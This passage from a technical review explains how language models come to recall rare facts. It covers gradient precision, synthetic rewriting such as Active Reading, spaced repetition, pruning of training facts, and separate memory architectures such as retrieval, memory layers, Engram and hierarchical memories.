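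The most informative comparison changed only the backward pass, the part of training that calculates gradients. The model still made its predictions with 16-bit arithmetic, but it learned from less precise gradients. This raised the validation loss by just 0.1%, yet the model needed 1.13 times as many exposures to learn a fact. When random noise of similar size and pattern was added to 16-bit gradients, it needed 1.11 times as many. The number of exposures a fact needs therefore depends on the learning rule as well as on the text and the model's design.

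Lu and Zhang trace the effect of noise to the way Adam calculates its steps. Without added noise, the step for a parameter with gradient *g* is about −η*g*/√*v*, where *v* is the running average of the squared gradient. Random errors with variance *s*² change the expected step to

$$-\eta\,\frac{g}{\sqrt{v+s^2}}.$$

The errors average out in the numerator because they are as often positive as negative, but their squares always increase the divisor. If *s*² equals *v*, each exposure moves the parameter only 71% as far as it would without the errors. A higher learning rate could make up for this, but it would also enlarge the noise that the errors add to each step.

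To separate these two effects, Lu and Zhang injected noise at twice the size of the 4-bit error. The model needed 1.10 times as many exposures when they added noise only to the divisor, and 1.33 times as many when they added it to both parts. They estimate that noise in the step itself caused about two thirds of the extra exposures (plausible range 38% to 91%). Raising the learning rate did not help. Full 4-bit training also produces systematic errors, so these proportions may not apply to it.

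Average loss hides most of this because frequent facts get more weight. In the biographies-only runs, equal numbers of people appeared 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 times, so the most frequent group accounted for half of the fact-bearing words. With 4-bit training, the loss on facts seen one to four times rose by 0.67–0.85 nats, while the loss on facts seen at least 32 times rose by no more than 0.07. The average increase was 0.32 nats with every fact weighted equally, but only 0.04 with facts weighted by frequency. Including the standard phrases that every biography repeats diluted the average increase further. In the web-text runs, the validation text contained none of the biographies, so it could not measure recall of them.

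Loss can make a remedy look more effective than it is. Lu and Zhang's adaptation of Nvidia's published 4-bit recipe closed 60% of the gap in loss on the biographies-only text, but only 42% of the gap in exposures on a logarithmic scale. Switching to 16-bit arithmetic for the last fifth of training did not help the model recover rare facts it had seen only before the switch.

Lu and Zhang show that a worse learning rule can raise the number of exposures a fact needs, but they don't identify one that does better than 16-bit training with Adam. They leave comparing optimisers to future work.

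### Adding exposures by rewriting text

If a fact appears too rarely for a model to learn, developers can write more text about it. In experiments with invented biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model could use facts more reliably when it had seen them in varied phrasings.

*Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby et al., 2026) compares repetition with variety by fine-tuning Qwen3 models on invented facts, one at a time. One of these facts was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. The repetitive training used the same statement in two formats, while the varied training used 24 examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and practical consequences.

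Models trained by repetition could often state a fact without being able to use it. For example, when asked whether a Zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen, a model might say that Zorvathine melts in the cold but still answer incorrectly. The researchers scored each answer on whether it included the relevant fact and on whether it was correct. The gap between the two scores was 26–28 percentage points after repetitive training, but only 3–4 points after varied training. More repetition did not consistently improve the use of facts in new situations.

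After the 4-billion-parameter model had learned twenty facts in a row, it correctly answered 46% of questions about the first nineteen if the training was varied, and 1% if it was repetitive. How well it remembered earlier facts depended on how the researchers taught the later ones. In another experiment, they taught the model one fact and then ten more. When the training on those ten was varied, the model correctly answered 44–48% of questions about the first fact, however it had learned that fact. When the training on the ten was repetitive, it correctly answered 8–9%.

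Varied examples therefore expose the model to a fact more often and make each exposure more useful. Retention may improve less in pretraining, where the surrounding text is already varied and the model doesn't train on one fact at a time. The method also needs another model to write the examples.

In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to whole documents. They started with 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens. For each document, GPT-4 Turbo listed the important people, places and concepts, and wrote about how pairs and groups of three were related in that document. This produced 455 million tokens, which the researchers used to continue pretraining Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

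The model then answered multiple-choice questions about the documents without access to them. Its accuracy improved 80% as much as it would have with access. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of the amount of generated text, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Simple rephrasing soon stopped helping, which Yang and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety.

Yang and colleagues generated about 350 tokens for each original one. Expanding Llama 3's 15-trillion-token training text at the same rate would produce about 5 quadrillion tokens, so the method is practical only for selected documents. The model that generates the text can also introduce errors. Yang and colleagues reduced this risk by giving it the source document each time.

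### Active Reading

In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) use a model to generate training text from documents. The model first generates study strategies suited to each document, such as making a timeline, linking new facts to familiar ones or writing quiz questions. It then applies each strategy to the document separately.

The researchers tested the method on 3,449 questions about obscure facts from Wikipedia. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the relevant articles in several ways, using about 4 billion words of generated text for each rewriting method.

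| Training on the relevant articles | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No further training | 7.4% |
| Repeating the articles | 15.9% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% |
| Active Reading | 66.3% |
| No further training, but the article supplied with the question | 65.9% |

For the 66.3% result, the model knew what kind of test to prepare for. Without that information, Active Reading still reached 63.3%.

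Lin and colleagues think Active Reading was more effective because its text was more varied. The number of facts covered doesn't explain the differences, since most of the answers appeared in every method's text and the generated questions covered slightly more of them than Active Reading did. If they are right about variety, Active Reading adds exposures to each fact and also helps the model learn more from each exposure.

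When Lin and colleagues added 4 or 16 times as many other Wikipedia articles to the training set, recall of the original facts fell substantially. They restored it by using a much higher learning rate and mixing in more ordinary pretraining text, even though the original articles' share of the text fell from 80% to 2.5%. The number of training steps on those articles stayed the same. Gu and colleagues' thresholds would suggest that a smaller share makes facts harder to learn, but they trained models from scratch in their main experiments. Lin and colleagues do not know why the ordinary text helped.

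They then used the method on all 6 million Wikipedia articles, generating 1 trillion tokens. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model, WikiExpert, answered 23.5% of questions on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, compared with 7.3% for the original Llama model and 17.1% for Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The gain on TriviaQA, which has more familiar questions, was smaller, from 64.3% to 68.5%.

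WikiExpert trained on 8 trillion tokens, including repeats and ordinary text, which is more than half as many as Llama 3's original training text contained, and it still missed more than three quarters of the SimpleQA questions. A small model can evidently learn far more rare facts than ordinary pretraining teaches it, but extra exposures at this scale take a lot of compute and do not produce complete recall.

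### Spacing repeats

Developers can also choose better times to repeat existing text. In *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how long a 100-million-parameter model retained an advantage on text it had already seen. Most of the advantage disappeared after another 1 to 5 billion tokens of training. This was true at every point they tested between 20 billion and 500 billion tokens, so the model did not get better at retaining text as training went on.

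They propose repeating text only after its effect has faded. When they cycled through the same 4 billion tokens in a fixed order, the loss fell as fast as it did with new text, although it remained higher. In another experiment, they trained models repeatedly on the same 0.8 billion tokens of mathematics, mixed with different amounts of web text. Accuracy on a mathematics test peaked after about 30 cycles when each full cycle was 0.85 billion tokens long, and after about 175 when it was 1.6 billion. Doubling the cycle length again brought no further benefit.

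Good spacing therefore lets developers repeat a text many more times before repetition becomes harmful. But the experiments measured loss and mathematical ability, not recall of facts, and Zuo and colleagues have not yet built a system that schedules repeats automatically. Waiting to repeat a text until the model's memory of it has faded may also be wrong for a fact such as a birthday, which the model must still remember when training ends. Keeping the gap between exposures below 5 billion tokens throughout a 15-trillion-token run would take about 3,000 exposures. Larger models may need fewer, since Huang and colleagues found that they forget less between exposures.

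### Learning more by training on fewer facts

Removing facts from the training text can increase the number that a model learns. Gu and colleagues demonstrated this with a 410-million-parameter model trained on web text mixed with 1.28 million invented biographies. The model recalled almost nothing about the people. Raising the biographies' share to 30% of the text did not help, and it lowered the model's scores on general tests by about 2 percentage points. The model learned more facts when the researchers kept only a random selection of the biographies and repeated them more often, with the total amount of biographical text unchanged.

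| Biographies kept | Accuracy over all the biographies | Approximate accuracy on those kept |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | near zero | near zero |
| 62.5% | near zero | near zero |
| 56.25% | 39.8% | 71% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 75% |
| 25% | 23.5% | 94% |

The last column assumes that the model knew nothing about the people left out. Keeping half of the biographies doubles how often each one appears, which was enough to pass the frequency threshold described earlier, but keeping 62.5% was not. The best fraction to keep is close to this threshold, so if a developer keeps slightly too many facts, the model could learn almost none of them.

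The method also worked on real biographies. Gu and colleagues collected Wikipedia biographies of 275,000 people, with ten paraphrases of each, and made them 10% of the training text for a partly trained model. Discarding half of the biographies quadrupled the number of facts the model learned.

Their other method keeps every person in the training data and adds brief records containing only a name, birth date and occupation, such as "Bio: N Ines Maddern B 9 November O schoolteacher". These records use fewer tokens to state the same facts, so each fact can appear more often without increasing the biographies' share of the training text. Adding records equal to 10% of the length of the original biographies roughly doubled the frequency of these facts, and the model learned four times as many. At 30%, the frequency roughly tripled and the model learned 20 times as many. These multiples look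 large because the model learned few facts without the short records. The records also take space from the full biographies, so details outside the three chosen categories appear less often.

Choosing facts at random is simple but may discard useful ones. *Cram Less to Fit More* (Ye, Feldman and Talwar, 2026) examines how to choose what to remove. It shows that when the training text contains more factual information than a model can hold, the model answers fewer questions correctly than its capacity would allow. An uneven distribution of facts makes the shortfall worse.

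A model can waste capacity by storing part of many facts instead of all of fewer facts. Suppose it has room for half of the birthdays in its training text, at 8.5 bits each. If it stores half of them completely, it answers at least 50% of birthday questions correctly. If it instead stores 4.25 bits about every birthday, it narrows each one to about 19 dates and answers only about 5% correctly. Both choices lower the average loss equally, so minimizing the loss doesn't favor the more accurate one.

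In *Oral Presentation 3*, a conference talk on this work, Talwar describes selection methods that use only the training loss. They limit the number of facts in the text and make their frequencies more even. Miao and Kearns's upweighting instead deliberately made a few records more frequent than the rest.

Pruning and random selection remove some facts from the training text to help the model learn others, and this affects the error floor. The remaining facts may appear so often that the singleton rate is very low, but that rate no longer estimates how many facts from the original source are missing. If users ask about people whose biographies the developer removed, the model can only guess or decline to answer.

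## Architectures that store facts in a separate memory

Even with rewritten training text or a different optimiser, a model stores facts in the same parameters as grammar and everything else it learns. Kalai and Vempala suggested that a different architecture might also remove errors on recorded facts, and the most direct such change is to give the model a separate memory for facts.

### A database and a calculator

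The extreme case is the database-and-calculator system that Kalai and colleagues used as a counterexample. Its database holds the answers to a fixed set of questions, one of which asks for gold's chemical symbol, and its calculator works out sums such as 3 + 8. The system declines to answer anything else.

An arbitrary fact such as Ines Maddern's birthday needs only one entry in a database, however rarely anyone has written it down. A short program can correctly compare any two seven-digit numbers, whereas a database of every pair would be impractical. A language model that can call a calculator has the same advantage as the program. It must still recognise that a question needs a calculation and copy the numbers correctly, but it doesn't have to work out every column of a long sum itself.

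The system can do almost nothing else that a language model does. It can't write a letter or answer a question outside its fixed set, and it predicts ordinary text very badly. Kalai and colleagues also mention two simpler systems that never err, one that always responds "I don't know" and one that copies out random training documents, but both of these predict text badly too. They cite proofs by other researchers that, for broad classes of language, any model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text.

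A practical system therefore keeps a language model for the writing and attaches a store of facts to it.

### Looking facts up in text

The simplest separate memory is a collection of documents. A program called a retriever turns every document into a vector, does the same with the user's question, and places the text of the documents with the closest vectors before the question. The model can then read the answer instead of recalling it. One copy of Maddern's obituary is enough, because the collection keeps the exact words and later training can't overwrite them.

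Kalai and Vempala say that their analysis justifies consulting a database of facts, even one drawn only from the training data. Such a database can make up for a model's failure to store or recall facts that recur, such as references, though it can't lower the missing mass. They add that developers might correct invented references by changing pretraining alone.

The benefit for obscure facts can be very large. In the Active Reading experiments, giving Llama 3.1 8B the relevant article raised its score from 7.4% to 65.9%. The researchers supplied the right article, so the gain doesn't reflect the difficulty of finding it. Even with the article, the model missed about a third of the questions.

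Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2026) tested the whole process, including the search, in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*. They gave small base models access to either Wikipedia or the models' own training data, a 70-terabyte collection of web pages. The table shows average scores on seven tests that need specific knowledge.

| Model size | No retrieval | Retrieval from the training data | Retrieval from Wikipedia |
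|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 32.8% | 32.6% | 35.0% |
| 410 million | 38.5% | 38.1% | 41.6% |
| 1.4 billion | 46.9% | 46.1% | 49.2% |

A database built only from the training data, the kind that Kalai and Vempala's argument supports, did slightly worse than no database. Pouransari and colleagues think ordinary web pages are too low-quality to serve as a reference source, and they expect a better retrieval system would be possible for models trained to follow instructions. The seven tests mix common facts with rare ones, and some mostly test common sense, so the averages don't show how retrieval affected facts that appeared once.

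A retriever might return a page about a different Maddern, or rank her obituary below thousands of other pages about birthdays. If the search finds nothing relevant, the model has to guess or abstain, as it would without a store. A model can also contradict a page it has been given. Kalai and Vempala note that models invent details even when users tell them to rely only on a given document. They see no statistical reason this must happen, since a checker could compare the output with the document and remove whatever doesn't match.

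### Memory layers

Developers can also build the store into the network. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) describes a layer that holds a long list of keys, each paired with a value. Both are vectors that the model learns during training. The layer turns the model's current internal state into a query *q*, finds the few keys that match it best, and returns a weighted average of their values:

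$$y = \sum_{i \in I} s_i\,v_i, \qquad s = \text{softmax}(K_I\,q),$$

where *I* is the set of best matches, *K<sub>I</sub>* holds their keys and the *v<sub>i</sub>* are their values. The softmax turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1. Comparing the query with every key would be slow, so each key consists of two halves. With 1,024 possible first halves and 1,024 second halves, there are about a million keys, but the layer only has to compare the query with 2,048 halves.

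In *Memory Layers at Scale*, Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024) used this design to add up to 128 billion parameters to a model with 1.3 billion. The added parameters need very little computation because the model reads only a few values for each token. On TriviaQA, the model's score rose from 32.6 without memory to 42.9 with a million memory values and 62.1 with 64 million. Llama 2 7B, which used about ten times as much computation and twice as much text, scored 64.0.

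The researchers also compared memory layers with a mixture-of-experts model, which divides many of its parameters into groups called experts and uses only some of the experts for each token. This model scored 31.5 with about the same total size as the million-value model. Memory layers therefore seem to be a particularly efficient way to add capacity for facts.

It is less clear whether these architectures also reduce the number of exposures needed to learn a fact. Adding a memory to an 8-billion-parameter model raised its TriviaQA score by 5.9 points after 200 billion training tokens and by 4.5 points after a trillion. Berges and colleagues suggest from such results that memory helps models learn facts faster. But on Natural Questions, another factual test, the gain grew from 0.8 to 1.8 points over the same period. The memory also added 64 billion parameters, and larger models tend to learn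 more from each exposure even without a separate memory. Neither test groups its facts by how often they appeared in training.

Memory layers should reduce interference between facts because each token uses only a small share of the memory, between 0.0002% and 0.03% according to *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). If Einstein and Maddern match different keys, training on a page about Einstein does not change the values stored for Maddern. Berges and colleagues hope that sparse updates will reduce forgetting and hallucinations, but they did not measure either in their experiments.

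### Engram

Engram, which DeepSeek researchers introduced in January 2026, uses the wording of the text to determine what to look up (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*). After each token, the model takes the last two tokens and the last three, ignoring differences such as capital letters. A fixed formula called a hash function converts each of these two sequences into one row number in each of eight tables, so the model reads sixteen rows. There are far more possible sequences than rows, so different sequences often share a row in one table, but two sequences will almost never share a row in all eight.

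The model joins the sixteen rows into one vector *e* and decides how much of it to use by comparing it with the current internal state *h*:

$$\text{gate} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\hat{h}\cdot\hat{k}}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad k = W_K\,e, \qquad \text{output} = \text{gate}\times W_V\,e.$$

Here *W<sub>K</sub>* and *W<sub>V</sub>* are learned matrices, hats mark vectors rescaled to a standard size, *d* is the dimension of those vectors, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. If the rows don't fit the context, the gate is close to zero and they contribute little to the output. After a little more processing, the model adds the output to its internal state.

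This memory differs from a database of answers because the model looks up rows by the last few tokens. Suppose that "Ines" and "Maddern" are one token each. In "Ines Maddern was born on", the model looks up her name when it reaches "Maddern". When it reaches "on", the last three tokens are "was born on", which lead to the same rows for everybody. The rest of the network still has to carry forward what the model found at the name and pick out the birthday. A question about "Ms Maddern" would lead to different rows from the ones that training on her obituary updated.

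Cheng and colleagues tested whether a memory is a better use of parameters than more experts by moving parameters from experts to memory while keeping the model's total size and computation fixed. In models with about 10 billion parameters, the validation loss fell from 1.7248 with experts alone to 1.7109 when about a fifth of the parameters not used for each token went to Engram. Moving many more into the memory raised the loss again, since looking things up can't replace computation.

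They then trained larger models on 262 billion tokens. The 27-billion-parameter Engram model had 55 experts per layer instead of 72, which made room for a memory of 5.7 billion parameters. A 40-billion-parameter version also had 55 experts per layer, but its memory had 18.5 billion parameters.

| Test | Experts only, 27 billion | Engram, 27 billion | Engram, 40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (mostly obscure facts) | 19.2% | 19.4% | 21.2% |
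| TriviaQA (more familiar facts) | 48.8% | 50.7% | 51.8% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4% | 60.4% | 60.6% |
| BBH (reasoning) | 50.9% | 55.9% | 57.5% |

At equal size, Engram hardly changed recall of obscure facts, although it improved reasoning by 5 points. Cheng and colleagues think that with lookups, the early layers no longer have to piece together familiar names and phrases. As evidence, they found that the fifth layer of the Engram model was most similar to about the twelfth layer of the model with only experts. Enlarging the memory improved recall on PopQA more, but it also raised the total number of parameters.

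With its memory switched off, the finished 27-billion-parameter model kept only 29–44% of its performance on factual tests but 81–93% on reading comprehension. Much of its factual knowledge was therefore stored in the memory. But the version with only experts and no memory had learned nearly as many of the PopQA facts.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Gate Decide*, ran a similar test on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a later model that uses Engram. When they set the Engram tables to zero, the model's PopQA score fell from 52.4% to about 16%, though its wrong answers were still well formed. This drop measures how much the finished model relies on its memory, but a model trained without one would have stored some of those facts elsewhere.

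Chen and colleagues also found that the model uses the memory most for rare names. In a question about the author of the novel *The Pianoplayers*, the gate was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". They counted how often text in a 115-million-token sample led to the same rows. The rows for "The" came up about half a million times, and those for the title at most 15 times. When they compressed the tables to about one bit per number, accuracy fell by 6.2 points on the least popular quarter of subjects but by only 1.5 on the most popular. The sample was not DeepSeek's training text, so we can't tell from these counts how many exposures the model needed.

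A small independent study found no clear gain in factual recall from a memory about as large as the model itself. *Bigger Model or Bigger Table?* (Kocur, 2026) tested Chorus, a related design, on Polish text printed before 1918. Kocur trained models with 16 million to 349 million parameters and tuned the learning rate separately for models with and without memory tables. On a 688-question quiz, Chorus did significantly better at only one of the five sizes, scoring 21.1% against the ordinary model's 16.1%. Two runs of the ordinary model at that size also differed significantly from each other. Setting the Chorus models' tables to zero lowered their scores below those of ordinary models.

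Much larger tables may help more. A 47-million-parameter model with tables about 22 times its size scored 16.4% on Kocur's quiz, compared with 12.3% without them. An ordinary model with 107 million parameters scores about the same, so the gain is small for roughly a billion added parameters. Measured by loss, each parameter in tables at least as large as the model replaced at most 0.31 ordinary parameters.

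### Fetching parameters by topic

Pouransari and colleagues' hierarchical memories fetch parameters according to the topic of a whole document. Before training, a program sorts the 3.2 billion documents in the training text into 16 groups by meaning, splits each group into 16 smaller ones, and repeats this until it has 65,536 groups at the fourth level. In the main experiments, each group at the first three levels has its own block of parameters. For each document or question, the program finds the closest first-level group, then the closest subgroup within it at each of the next two levels, and adds the three matching blocks to the model's feed-forward layers. A model with 160 million parameters fetches about 18 million more from a bank of 4.6 billion.

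With this memory, the small model's average score on the tests of specific knowledge rose from 34.1% to 40.3%. When the researchers replaced the fetched blocks with a single general-purpose block of the same size, the model scored 35.7%, so most of the gain came from fetching parameters on the right topic. The memory models also trained twice as long as the originals, but the extra training does not explain the gain. Doubling the training of an ordinary 410-million-parameter model raised its score only from 40.9% to 41.1%, while the version with memory reached 45.9%.

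The researchers also asked models for the atomic numbers of the chemical elements and sorted the elements into five groups by how often they appeared in the training text. On the rarest group, a 1.4-billion-parameter model answered 17% correctly without memory and 83% with it. Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring recall against exposure count, but each group has only about 24 elements, and the researchers counted mentions of an element rather than statements of its atomic number. Even the rarest element is far better documented than an obscure person such as a village schoolteacher. Other training can achieve the same result without a separate memory, since Llama 3.2 1B gave 96.6% of the atomic numbers correctly before the researchers added one.

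### Sparse updates and rare facts

Ordinary parameters receive gradients from every document, but memory parameters receive gradients only from the documents that use them. Suppose 100 of the 3.2 billion documents state a certain fact. The fact then appears in one of every 32 million documents that update an ordinary parameter. If all 100 belong to the same third-level group, which has about 780,000 documents on average, the fact appears in one of every 7,800 documents that update that group's block. The fact still appears only 100 times, but far less unrelated training comes between appearances to erase it. Pouransari and colleagues give this as the reason their memories can hold rare knowledge.

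The same separation can harm a rare fact. If the program puts Maddern's obituary in a group about local news and a history of her school in a group about education, each of the most specialised blocks trains on only one of the two documents. A question about her birthday might then fetch a third block that trained on neither.

A related problem is that when a memory has too many slots, each slot gets very little training. *User as Engram* (2026) compared Engram tables of five sizes. The smallest could not keep enough facts apart, and the largest had undertrained slots. With half a billion tokens of training text, a table with 10 million parameters scored 1.00 on one measure, while one with 51 million scored 0.62. The larger table did better when there was more text. Cheng and colleagues train Engram's tables at five times the usual learning rate, which may partly compensate for each row being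 used so rarely.

*Engram Injection* (2026) makes a more direct comparison, using facts added to a model after pretraining. With one shared set of added parameters, the model recalled all of 20 facts, but only 88% of 60 and 39% of 150. With a bank that had a separate place for each fact, it recalled all 150. Less interference could explain this, but so could differences in capacity or in the training each fact received, because the total amount of training was fixed. The bank took about 220 kilobytes per fact, roughly 200,000 times the 8.5 bits in a birthday. Storing the obituary as plain text would take much less space.

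No one seems to have measured how many exposures these architectures need to learn an arbitrary fact. Lu and Zhang's exposure multiplier would be a good way to do it. Comparing it between models of equal total size, with and without a memory, would distinguish faster learning from extra capacity.

### Facts that nobody recorded

A separate memory could in principle store every fact that appears only once in the training data, but it can't contain a fact that isn't in any document. Developers can add documents to a text store after training, but this helps only if somebody has recorded the missing facts.

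A database has a clear advantage over memories built into networks when a fact is missing, because a search for an absent name returns nothing and the system can respond "I don't know". Engram's hash function, by contrast, maps every sequence of tokens to some row, including an invented name, and a hierarchical memory fetches the closest blocks whatever the question. A model with either kind of memory must still distinguish the names it has learned from those it hasn't, and Guo and Li's theorem implies that this requires additional storage.
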